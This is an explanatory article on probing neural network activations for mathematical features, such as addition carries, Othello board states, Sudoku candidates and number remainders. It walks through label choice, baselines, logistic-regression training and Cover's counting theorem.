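# Testing whether a neural network encodes a mathematical feature: linear probes, nonlinear probes and the majority-class baseline

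## What is a probe, and what does it mean for a network to encode a feature?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether those activations predict some property of the network's input. The network itself stays fixed. If the network adds numbers, the property might be whether a column receives a carry; if it composes permutations, the property might be whether the result is even or odd. Probing belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. It is popular there largely because it requires only a set of inputs, the activations they produce, and a label for each input.

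Both high and low scores can mislead researchers, who often take a high score to show that the network encodes the property and a low score to show that it doesn't.

### A network that adds

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which combines numbers using learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, first splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in arithmetic, often single digits) and then keeps one vector of numbers per token position. The text "555+448=" has eight positions if every digit is its own token. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the activation at layer l as

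h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and f(l) is the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Every layer adds to what is already there, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. So something an early layer writes can persist to the end whether or not any later layer does anything with it. It also matters which position a probe takes its activations from. In a model that works from left to right, the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. At the first 4 of "448" the network has not yet received the digits that settle whether the hundreds column gets a carry, and no probe at that position can be reliably right about it.

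Small networks trained only on arithmetic are a convenient running example. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 such networks to add, subtract or do both. Most had two or three layers and about ten million parameters, and 29 of the 46 got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong.

Take such a network and ask about the carry. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the units, and write D(n) and D′(n) for the two digits in column n. With c(0) = 0, the carries are

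c(n+1) = 1 if D(n) + D′(n) + c(n) ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

In 555+448 the units sum to 13, so c(1) = 1. The tens then sum to 5+4+1 = 10, so c(2) = 1 and the hundreds column receives a carry. Without the carry from the units, the tens would have summed to 9 and produced no carry. A carry can therefore depend on digits far to the right, and weak networks make mistakes in such cases. For example, an earlier one-layer model that Quirke and colleagues describe answered 0901 to 555+446. The feature to look for is c(2), the carry into the hundreds column, which is a property of the input that the network may or may not represent.

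### The probe itself

To build the probe, a researcher runs the network on several thousand random sums, saves the activation at "=" after some layer, and computes the target, c(2), from the digits of each sum. The researcher fits the probe on most of the examples, the training set, and measures its accuracy as the share of the remaining examples, the test set, that it labels correctly. The split matters because a probe with hundreds of adjustable weights can memorise its training examples. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron with one small hidden layer, can draw a curved boundary between the classes.

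If 90% of the test labels are the same, a probe's 90% accuracy is no evidence that the network encodes the feature. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs the most common label would score the same, since its accuracy equals that label's share of the test set, called the majority rate. Label imbalance is a minor problem for c(2), because the carry is 1 in 49.5% of random sums, but many other mathematical features are far more lopsided.

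Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) did this for carries in three-digit sums in a large language model, using equal numbers of carries and non-carries so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy began to climb around layer 14 and was near 100% by layer 19 for the units, tens and hundreds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the probing data. A change in any of these can move the curve, so the curve doesn't necessarily show the network working out the carry.

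### History

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, without altering the networks, and likened these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

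Work on language had started slightly earlier under other names. Belinkov traces it to two groups that trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015 to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Studies of translation networks and sentence vectors followed over the next three years. Researchers also began probing for mathematical features early. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) probed small networks that evaluated bracketed sums. They wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state", and this rule for interpreting results is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing.

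### Decodable, represented, used

"The network encodes the carry" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to prove one and announce another.

The weakest claim is that the carry is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe predicts it from the activations better than is possible without them. The kind of probe matters because information can be present in a form that some probes can't use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the picture. Similarly, a later layer in their networks cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from, yet linear probes do better on later layers because the information there is in a form they can use more easily.

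A stronger claim is that the network represents the carry in a simple form, for instance with all the carrying sums on one side of a single direction and a clear gap between them and the rest, whatever the digits were. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, call this a usable format. Their example of its absence is the retina, whose signals do contain the identity of an object but need a great deal of further processing before a simple decoder can get it out. They describe linear decoding as a standard test of format, which is reasonable, but the carry shows how far the test can mislead. The hundreds column receives a carry exactly when

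10·(D(1) + D′(1)) + (D(0) + D′(0)) ≥ 100.

The left side is a weighted sum of four digits. If the activation at "=" contained only copies of those digits, each along its own direction, a linear probe could in principle learn the weights 10, 10, 1 and 1 and score 100% even though the network had not computed a carry, because the probe would be doing the arithmetic. In practice the probe would need some precision to distinguish 99 from 100 on a scale that runs from 0 to 198. A feature can be decodable even when the network is untrained. Alain and Bengio put probes on a handwritten-digit classifier with random weights, and its untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

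The arrangement of the activations gives better evidence of a simple form. Quirke and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual attention heads along their main directions of variation and found three separate clusters: digit pairs that certainly produce a carry, pairs that certainly don't, and pairs that sum to 9, where whether they carry depends on the column to the right. If the heads were only copying the digits, there would be no obvious reason for three clusters.

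The strongest claim is that the network uses the carry, and only an intervention can support it. The researcher changes an activation in the middle of a computation and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. A common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. When Quirke and colleagues swapped activations between sums that differed only in the deciding carry, only the answer digit affected by that carry changed. Swaps between sums with the same carry did not change it. This is good evidence that these small networks use the carry.

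The same feature behaved differently in a general-purpose language model. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, for the carries into and out of each column. Linear probes recovered them about equally well at every layer. Dalton then tried to change the carry, using pairs of sums in which flipping one incoming carry should alter only one answer digit. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not produce the right change, so accurate probes did not provide a way to control the sum. Patching the eight tokens before the column's calculation gave the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap succeeded in 12.5% of pairs in the final model and 1.6% in an earlier training checkpoint. Olmo may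 still use its carries, because they could be spread across places the swaps did not touch or take a nonlinear form. Dalton leaves both possibilities open.

A network can also use a feature at different layers from those where a probe decodes it best. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a transformer that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe predicts that attribute best at layer 8, but changing the activations there has no effect on the output. Injecting the same change past the network's midpoint recovers most of the effect, even though little is decodable at those layers. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so it gives little reason to expect layer 8 to be special elsewhere.

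Even at a single layer, a probe may rely on parts of the activation that hardly affect the network's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into sparse components and finds that deleting those that matter to both the probe and the output flips the model's answers much more than deleting an equal number that matter only to the probe. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note something similar in human vision. Object category can be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.

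Researchers disagree about what counts as a representation or a feature. Baker and colleagues doubt that a single definition of representation would satisfy even all of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the word only when an activation carries the information, the model uses it, and the activation can also misrepresent, for example by signaling a carry where there is none and so producing a wrong digit. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which discusses these criteria as Harding proposed them in 2023, treats the last one as unnecessary. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of "feature". For probing, it is better to define a feature as just a property of the input, because requiring causal relevance assumes the answer to the question that the experiment is meant to test.

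### What is special about mathematical features

Most early probing dealt with language, where people have to annotate the data. Belinkov points out that this limits researchers to existing annotated datasets, which are often in English and cover only certain properties. For the carry, a formula gives the exact label without annotation, and five-digit addition alone offers ten billion questions. Researchers can also generate more examples of rare cases, such as the longest chains of carries, which appear in roughly three of every 10,000 random ten-digit sums.

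The input also completely determines a label such as c(2). With a label such as sarcasm, two annotators may disagree about the same sentence, and then no probe can match both. Once the network has received all the digits, a probe can in principle reach 100% accuracy, and any shortfall comes from the activations, the probe or its training. For the same reason, the claim that the activations contain the information is nearly empty. Any activation from which the digits can be reconstructed also determines the carry, so a powerful enough probe with enough data could compute the carry itself.

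Finally, people can write down candidate algorithms and probe for the intermediate values each one would compute. Hupkes and colleagues did this for bracketed sums. Suppose a network reading 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) has just received the 3. A procedure that finishes each bracket separately holds −1, the value of the inner bracket so far, while one that keeps a running total holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained linear probes to predict both sequences of values from a recurrent network with only 15 hidden units. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. The network's method evidently resembled the running total, though not perfectly, since the probes did badly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right.

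A network need not use a particular algorithm just because that algorithm is correct. Quirke and colleagues cite an analysis which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds by combining lookup tables with estimates of magnitude. Their own small networks share one overall algorithm but differ in the details. Some also compute a simpler, redundant carry for each column from that column's two digits alone, while others add just as well without it.

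## How is a mathematical hypothesis turned into labels?

To probe for "the carry", a researcher must first give each activation a numerical label, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which label to use. For the carry into the hundreds column in the small addition networks of Quirke and colleagues, the obvious label is the true carry, c(2). A researcher could also use the simpler carry that some of those networks compute from the tens digits alone, or a label with three values to match the clusters in the networks' attention heads.

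The true carry and the simpler one differ only when the tens digits sum to 9 and the units produce a carry. This happens in 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5% of random sums, so a probe that detects only the simpler carry would still score 95.5% on the true one. Such a high score makes the poor choice of label hard to notice. A poor choice of label can also make a probe fail on a network that represents the feature almost perfectly. The best-known example comes from a board game.

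### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of squares played so far and had to predict a legal next move. It chose an illegal one 0.01% of the time.

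The researchers then asked whether the activations encode the board. They labelled every square black, white or empty and trained probes at each layer. The linear probes' error never fell below 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network. MLP probes reduced the error to 1.7%, but on the untrained copy they barely outperformed the linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

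Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was suspicious of this and looked at individual neurons. Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) describes one that was active on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. These are the same condition if the network tracks whose disc is on a square instead of the disc's colour. Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were nearly perfect, and each was close to the negative of the other.

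The algebra is short. For an occupied square, let q be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

m = s·q

is +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move. Suppose the activation has a direction whose coordinate is m. On black's turns the coordinate equals the colour, and on white's turns it equals minus the colour. Over a whole game, black discs have m = +1 about half the time, and so do white discs, so no threshold on m can separate them. A second direction for s doesn't help. The four combinations of s and m are the corners of a square, with black discs at two opposite corners and white discs at the other two, and no straight line has both black corners on one side and both white corners on the other. An MLP can compute the product of s and m, and Nanda suspects that the successful MLP probes did exactly this.

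Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty and probed the same network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the comparison with far less training data for the probes. The lowest error rates were:

| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
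|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Black/white/empty, MLP | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | – | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Even the 75% accuracy of the linear black/white probes shows little ability to detect colour. On average, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 30/64 + ½ × 34/64, or 73%. Empty squares are easy to recognise because a square is empty until someone plays there, and Nanda and colleagues identified them with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention.

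The new labels also fit how the network uses the board. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the activations, the network's predicted moves contained on average 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The more complex edits based on the MLP probe resulted in 0.12 errors on average, so the simple method worked at least as well.

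The original finding was correct for the labels "black" and "white" but did not extend to every way of labelling the board, which was hard to see in advance. Nanda recounts that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a linear representation, while Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, expected a nonlinear one. In hindsight, the game's symmetry was a strong hint. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, and so do the labels "mine" and "theirs".

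Nanda and colleagues define relative labels by whether the move number is odd or even, but a player with no legal move has to pass. If the input doesn't mark passes, counting moves gives every disc the wrong owner from the pass onwards. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, therefore computes the labels from the player whose turn it actually is.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board in another linear form. It trained a board probe to 99.4% accuracy, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe scored 33%, no better than a random choice among three labels, so the test gave no sign of a second copy. The score is oddly low, though, because always answering "empty" should do better unless the classes were balanced.

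### Cells, or rows, columns and boxes

The Othello labels used the right unit, the square, and only described it wrongly, but Sudoku labels can use the wrong unit. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each training sequence lists the clues as placements ("row 3, column 5 is 9"), then an end-of-clues marker, then the steps of a solving program, including its wrong guesses. The trained network completed 97.5% of unseen grids correctly.

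The researchers took activations at the end-of-clues marker. They first labeled them with the digit in each cell, which is probably what a person would choose. They trained 81 linear probes, one per cell, to predict which of the nine digits the cell held. Accuracy reached about 80% after layer 4 and stayed there.

With Othello in mind, the researchers switched to probing for candidates. A digit is a candidate for an empty Sudoku cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. Yes/no probes, one for each of the 729 pairs of cell and digit, recovered the full candidate sets perfectly in layers 4 to 6. The probe directions were not independent, however. For a given digit, the probes for two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared only a row, a column or a box, about 0.65 if they shared two of these, and about 0 if they shared none.

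These numbers have a simple explanation. Let P(S, d) be 1 if digit d is present in S, where S is a row, a column or a box. Then d is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when

P(row, d) + P(column, d) + P(box, d) < ½.

Candidacy is therefore determined by comparing a weighted sum of three presence labels with a threshold, which is what a linear probe computes. If each presence label has its own direction, and these directions are orthogonal and equally long, a candidate probe points along the negative of the sum of three of them. Two such sums have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if they share one term and 2/3 if they share two, very close to the measured values.

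So Kniazev and Fijalkow probed for presence directly, training 243 yes/no probes to predict whether a given digit is in a given row, column or box. From the middle layers on, these reached perfect exact match, which counts a prediction for a digit as correct only if it is right for all 27 rows, columns and boxes. They also stayed accurate in the last layer, where the candidate probes got worse.

However, presence labels do not determine what is in each cell. If a grid has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, moving them to row 2, column 1 and row 1, column 4 changes the contents of four cells. The same rows, columns and boxes still contain a 5, so all 27 labels for the digit are unchanged. A network that encoded only presence would have enough information to find candidates, but a probe for cell contents could do no better than an informed guess. One would expect the 80% plateau from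 such a network, but the cells could also be encoded nonlinearly, since the study trained only linear probes.

To test whether the network uses the presence directions, the researchers took 300 boards together with the next board in the solution, on which one more cell contained a digit. They copied the components along three directions (that digit in that cell's row, column and box) from the later activation x₂ into the earlier one x₁:

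x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ·x₂ − ŵ·x₁) ŵ

where the sum runs over the three unit-length probe directions ŵ. If the network uses these directions, it should now treat the digit as already placed. The score (logit) of the correct placement, 16.8 on average before the change, fell by about 25 at layer 4, and the network's top choice changed in over 99% of cases. In 73% of cases the new top choice was itself a valid placement, so the edit had not simply scrambled the activation. The change of top choice is weak evidence taken alone, because edits at the earliest layer produced it almost as often, but the score fell only 14 points there.

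When the researchers applied the presence probes at later tokens in the solution without refitting them, exact match fell towards zero as the grid filled up. But AUROC, the probability that a present digit gets a higher probe score than an absent one, stayed at 1.0 for layers 4 to 7, so the direction still ranked every case correctly and only the threshold was wrong. For example, if present digits score −2 and absent ones −6 while the threshold remains at 0, the probe labels every digit absent, even though nearly all are present by that stage. Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the failure to a threshold fitted on much emptier grids. A different share of present digits can't by itself make a threshold fail if it separates the two classes perfectly, so the scores must have shifted as well.

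### Numbers, remainders and angles

"The network represents the number n" might mean that its size is decodable, or its remainder after division by 10 (its residue class modulo 10, which is just its last digit), or both. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, construct an example that shows how far these can come apart. Give each n from 0 to 999 an activation consisting of one number,

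e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·⌊n/10⌋

where ⌊n/10⌋ is n without its last digit. With A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is n itself, and linear regression recovers the number exactly. A linear probe for the last digit is almost useless. It can cut the line into at most ten intervals and give each a single label, while the last digits run 0, 1, …, 9 over and over, so it gets at most 10.9% right. With A = 1 and B = 0.001 the last-digit probe is perfect, and linear regression explains less than 0.1% of the variation in n.

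The choice of divisor also affects how well a probe can identify remainders. In eight pretrained language models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues found that linear probes on the input vectors of number tokens identified remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. For remainders modulo 7, the probes performed at or near chance on all but the largest model. This is probably because people write numbers in base 10. When the researchers trained networks on addition in base 15, the remainders that became decodable were those modulo 3, 5 and 15.

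Remainders also form a cycle. A regression with the digits 0 to 9 as its target puts 9 and 0 at opposite ends, although adding 1 to a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 0. A circular probe avoids this by turning each remainder k modulo m into an angle,

θ(k) = 2πk/m.

Modulo 10, each step around the circle is 36°, so 7 sits at 252° and 8 at 288°. Adding remainders means adding their angles. For 7 + 8, the sum is 252° + 288° = 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the angle of 5, the remainder of 15. The probe learns a linear map from the activation to a plane, scales the result to length 1 and chooses the remainder whose angle is nearest.

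Fu and colleagues applied this probe to two networks trained only on addition. For the network trained on numbers of up to nine digits, the probe identified the last digit of test numbers 84% of the time. For the one trained on numbers of up to three digits, it did so 11% of the time, where chance is 10%. The difference probably comes from the tokens, each of which holds up to three digits. A nine-digit sum takes three tokens, and the network has to add modulo 1000 to produce each of them. In the three-digit task, every sum was below 1000 and fitted in one token, so the network never had to reduce a sum modulo 1000.

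An ordinary ten-way linear probe was almost perfect on the nine-digit network. The circular probe is stricter because it requires all ten classes to lie in order around one circle. A network that stored odd/even along one direction and the remainder modulo 5 along other directions could score well on the ten-way probe but poorly on the circular one.

### Raw values and logarithms

When a target ranges over several orders of magnitude, a few huge values can dominate a linear regression on the raw scale, because the regression minimises squared error. For this reason Garg, who probed a transformer trained to combine the results of statistical studies, took the logarithm of one target. This changed its skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, from 3.9 to −0.6. The raw and logarithmic scales also test different hypotheses. If an activation has log n along a direction, n itself is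 an exponential function of that coordinate, not a linear one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of a distance, and ask whether it represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, a question that examining the neuron can't answer.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed language models with seven to eight billion parameters and labelled each numeral with log₂ of its value. Some numerals were in ordinary notation (570) and others in scientific notation (5.7 × 10²). In Mistral-7B, a linear probe trained on both notations recovered values with a median error of 2.3% in artificial prompts (about 0.03 on the log₂ scale) and 19% in scientific papers. Probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.56 in one case and 0.34 in the reverse. So the single-notation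 probes had partly learned the notation, and only training on both gave a direction that worked for size in both.

The same study turned another hypothesis, that the model encodes which of two numbers a and b is larger, into three different targets. The first was the separate values log₂ a and log₂ b, whose predictions the researchers then compared. The second was log₂(a/b), and the third was the yes/no answer to "is a > b?" When the numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the separate predictions did no better than chance. The log-ratio probe was more accurate at every ratio, and in four of the seven models the yes/no probe was much more accurate still. Anyone who had tried only the separate magnitudes would have concluded that these models don't distinguish close numbers. The differences in accuracy may not be due only to the targets, though, because the researchers predicted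 the separate magnitudes from the tokens of the numerals and the other two targets from the last token of the prompt.

### Layer and token

The choice of layer and token can change a probe's result as much as the choice of formula can. In the Sudoku network, presence probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on each other's layers. Probes and edits can also work best at different layers, as in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. Baldwin found that Othello probes were most accurate at layer 6, but replacing the whole board representation worked most cleanly at layers 4 and 5.

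Tokens can be unrepresentative as well. Nanda left out the first and last few moves of each game, partly because activations on the first move were about 20 times as large as those on the other moves. When a number spans several tokens, the last one doesn't determine its value, so a probe on that token's input vector could not recover, for example, the remainder modulo 7. Fu and colleagues therefore took the last token's activation from a middle layer, after attention had brought in information from the earlier digits. As before, probes decoded remainders modulo 10 almost perfectly, but not remainders modulo 7.

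### Listing the alternatives before probing

Most of these alternatives could have been on a list before anyone trained a probe. A reasonable procedure, with the carry as the example, is:

1. **Write the hypothesis as a formula and name every quantity in it.** For c(2) these include the sum of the tens digits, the carry from the units and the total of the last two columns.
2. **Write each quantity in other forms.** Consider the value, its logarithm and its remainder, and both absolute and relative descriptions. Look for changes to the input that leave the correct output alone, as with swapping the colours and the turn in Othello, and include labels that those changes leave alone too. If the task has rules, include the quantities the rules mention.
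3. **Work out which labels determine which others.** Let t be 0, 1 or 2 when the tens digits sum to at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10. Then c(2) = 1 exactly when t + c(1) ≥ 2. A linear probe can therefore get c(2) from separate directions for t and c(1), much as it could from copied digits. The reverse does not hold, because c(2) = 1 leaves open whether t is 1 or 2.
4. **Count how often the labels disagree, and generate test cases where they do.** Random sums separate the true carry from the simpler one only 4.5% of the time. If the tens digits always sum to 9, the simpler carry is always 0, and the true one is 1 in 45% of cases.
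5. **Choose the layers, tokens and score in advance, and report every target tried.** The best of twenty targets will look good partly by luck, so its final score should come from examples that played no part in choosing it.
6. **If a target fails, split the data before giving up on it.** Train separate probes for each value of some variable that might reverse the label's meaning, such as whose turn it is, and compare their directions. Two accurate probes that point in opposite directions mean that the label needs to be relative to that variable.

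## How is a logistic-regression probe trained?

Once every input has a label, we can train the probe with standard statistical methods. Most mistakes come from using data at the wrong stage. In our running example, the probe predicts c(2), the carry into the hundreds column, from activations at the "=" token.

### Collecting and splitting the examples

The researcher saves each sum's label and the activations it produces at every layer, then divides the sums among the training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and the test set.

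The probes in *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) take a language model's activation just before the model starts to answer a problem and predict whether the answer will be correct. Vera split the examples 60/20/20. The model received every problem under three different prompts, and Vera kept all three versions in the same set. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by matching a test problem to another version of it in the training set.

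Mathematical data contains many such near-duplicates. The sums 555+448 and 448+555 have the same carries in every column, so they belong in the same set. Overlap between sequences can be harder to see. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which a rule computes each number from the two before it, modulo 127. Under a given rule, any two consecutive numbers determine everything that follows, so a test sequence that shares a pair with a training sequence continues identically from that pair on. The researchers therefore allowed no pair from a test sequence to appear in any training sequence. They did this for the network's own data, but it makes equal sense for a probe's data.

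After splitting, the researcher standardises each coordinate j of the activations:

x̃ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / sⱼ

where μⱼ and sⱼ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation in the training set. Using the whole dataset would let the test examples influence the probe. Standardising matters because the fitting procedure penalises large weights. A coordinate that varies by 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies by 1 to have the same effect, and under a squared penalty that weight costs 10,000 times as much.

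### The model, the loss and the intercept

For a yes/no feature, the probe turns a standardised activation x into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of d weights, one per coordinate, and b is a number called the intercept. The probe predicts 1 when p is above ½, which happens when w·x + b is positive. The boundary between the two predictions is therefore a hyperplane, the equivalent in d dimensions of a line in the plane.

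Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over the N training examples with labels yᵢ. The first part, the cross-entropy, is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part, the L2 penalty, grows with the squared length of w, and λ sets its strength.

The gradient is simple. The derivative of σ(z) is p(1 − p), which cancels the denominators from the logarithms, so the derivative of one example's cross-entropy with respect to its score z = w·x + b is just p − y. Hence

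∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ + λw

∂L/∂b = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

Each example contributes to the gradient of the loss in proportion to the probe's error on it. The loss is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. When λ > 0 the minimum is also unique, so every solver that runs to convergence on the same data with the same λ finds the same probe.

When all the weights are zero, p is the same for every example. ∂L/∂b is then zero only when p equals π, the share of training examples labelled 1, which gives b = log(π/(1 − π)). If 90% of the labels are 1, b is log 9, or about 2.2, and the probe outputs 0.9 for every activation. The probe can therefore always make the majority guess, and fitting the weights as well can lower the training loss but not raise it. Fitting them doesn't help at "=" before the first layer, because the activation there is the same vector for every sum of a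 given format and the probe can use only the intercept b.

This guarantee covers only the training loss, so accuracy on test data can still fall below the majority rate, for instance through overfitting or an uneven split. The guarantee also assumes that the penalty excludes the intercept b, but some solvers shrink b too, which pulls the probabilities towards ½. Class weights, which make rare classes count for more, change the frequencies that the intercept reproduces.

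### Two steps by hand

In this example, the tens digits of every sum add up to 9 or less, so the hundreds column receives a carry exactly when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry. The activation has two coordinates, one for each condition, equal to 1 if the condition holds and −1 if it doesn't. The training set contains one sum for each of the four combinations of conditions, so 25% of the sums have a carry into the hundreds. The weights start at zero and the intercept at log(1/3) ≈ −1.10, so the probe initially assigns every sum a 25% probability of a carry.

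| Tens sum to 9 | Units carry | Label y | p at start | p − y | p after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The gradient for the first weight is

¼ × (−0.75 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25) = −0.25,

and by symmetry the second weight has the same gradient. The errors sum to zero, so the intercept stays put, and the penalty contributes nothing while the weights are zero. A step of size 2 against the gradient gives w = (0.5, 0.5).

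The loss falls from 0.56 to 0.36, but accuracy stays at 75% because all four probabilities are still below ½. The probe already gives the carrying sum the highest probability, but it still predicts "no carry" for all four sums. With λ = 0.1, a second step takes the weights to about 0.72 each and the intercept to −1.14. This raises the carrying sum's probability to 0.57 and accuracy to 100%.

Once a hyperplane separates the classes, multiplying w and b by a number greater than 1 always brings the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and reduces the loss, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. The penalty keeps them finite.

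### More than two classes

A feature with k classes, such as the last digit of a number, needs a weight vector and an intercept for each class c. The softmax function turns the k scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(w_c·x + b_c) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The cross-entropy is now the average of −log p for the correct class, and the penalty adds up the squared lengths of all k weight vectors. The gradient for w_c keeps its form,

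(1/N) Σ (p_ic − y_ic) xᵢ + λw_c,

where y_ic is 1 if example i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Zero weights again reproduce the class frequencies, and the boundary between any two classes is still flat. The probe has k(d + 1) adjustable numbers, so a ten-class probe on activations with 768 coordinates has 7,690.

### More dimensions than examples

Activations in a language model with seven billion parameters typically have about 4,000 coordinates, and researchers often have fewer labelled examples than that. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones.

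The standard reference is a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, although Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying theorem to Ludwig Schläfli in the 19th century. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points on a hyperplane. There are 2^N ways to label the points 0 or 1. The number of labellings that some hyperplane separates perfectly is

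2 × Σ (N−1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to d.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the version for hyperplanes through the origin, where the sum stops at d − 1 because there is no intercept. The proof adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point's label is forced. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point uses up one dimension, so if C(N, d) is the count for N points,

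C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

Repeating this step down to a single point gives the sum.

When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N, so every labelling is separable. The same result follows from requiring w·xᵢ + b to be +1 for each example labelled 1 and −1 for each labelled 0. This gives N equations in d + 1 unknowns, which always have a solution when the points are in general position. In the plane, a line can separate three points under all 8 labellings but four points under only 14 of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail give one pair of opposite corners the label 1 and the other pair the label 0. Black and white discs formed the same pattern in the Othello network.

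At N = 2(d + 1), exactly half of all labellings are separable. Cover's earlier report on the same results, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), therefore puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight. According to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, this led to a rule of thumb that the number of features should be at most half the number of examples.

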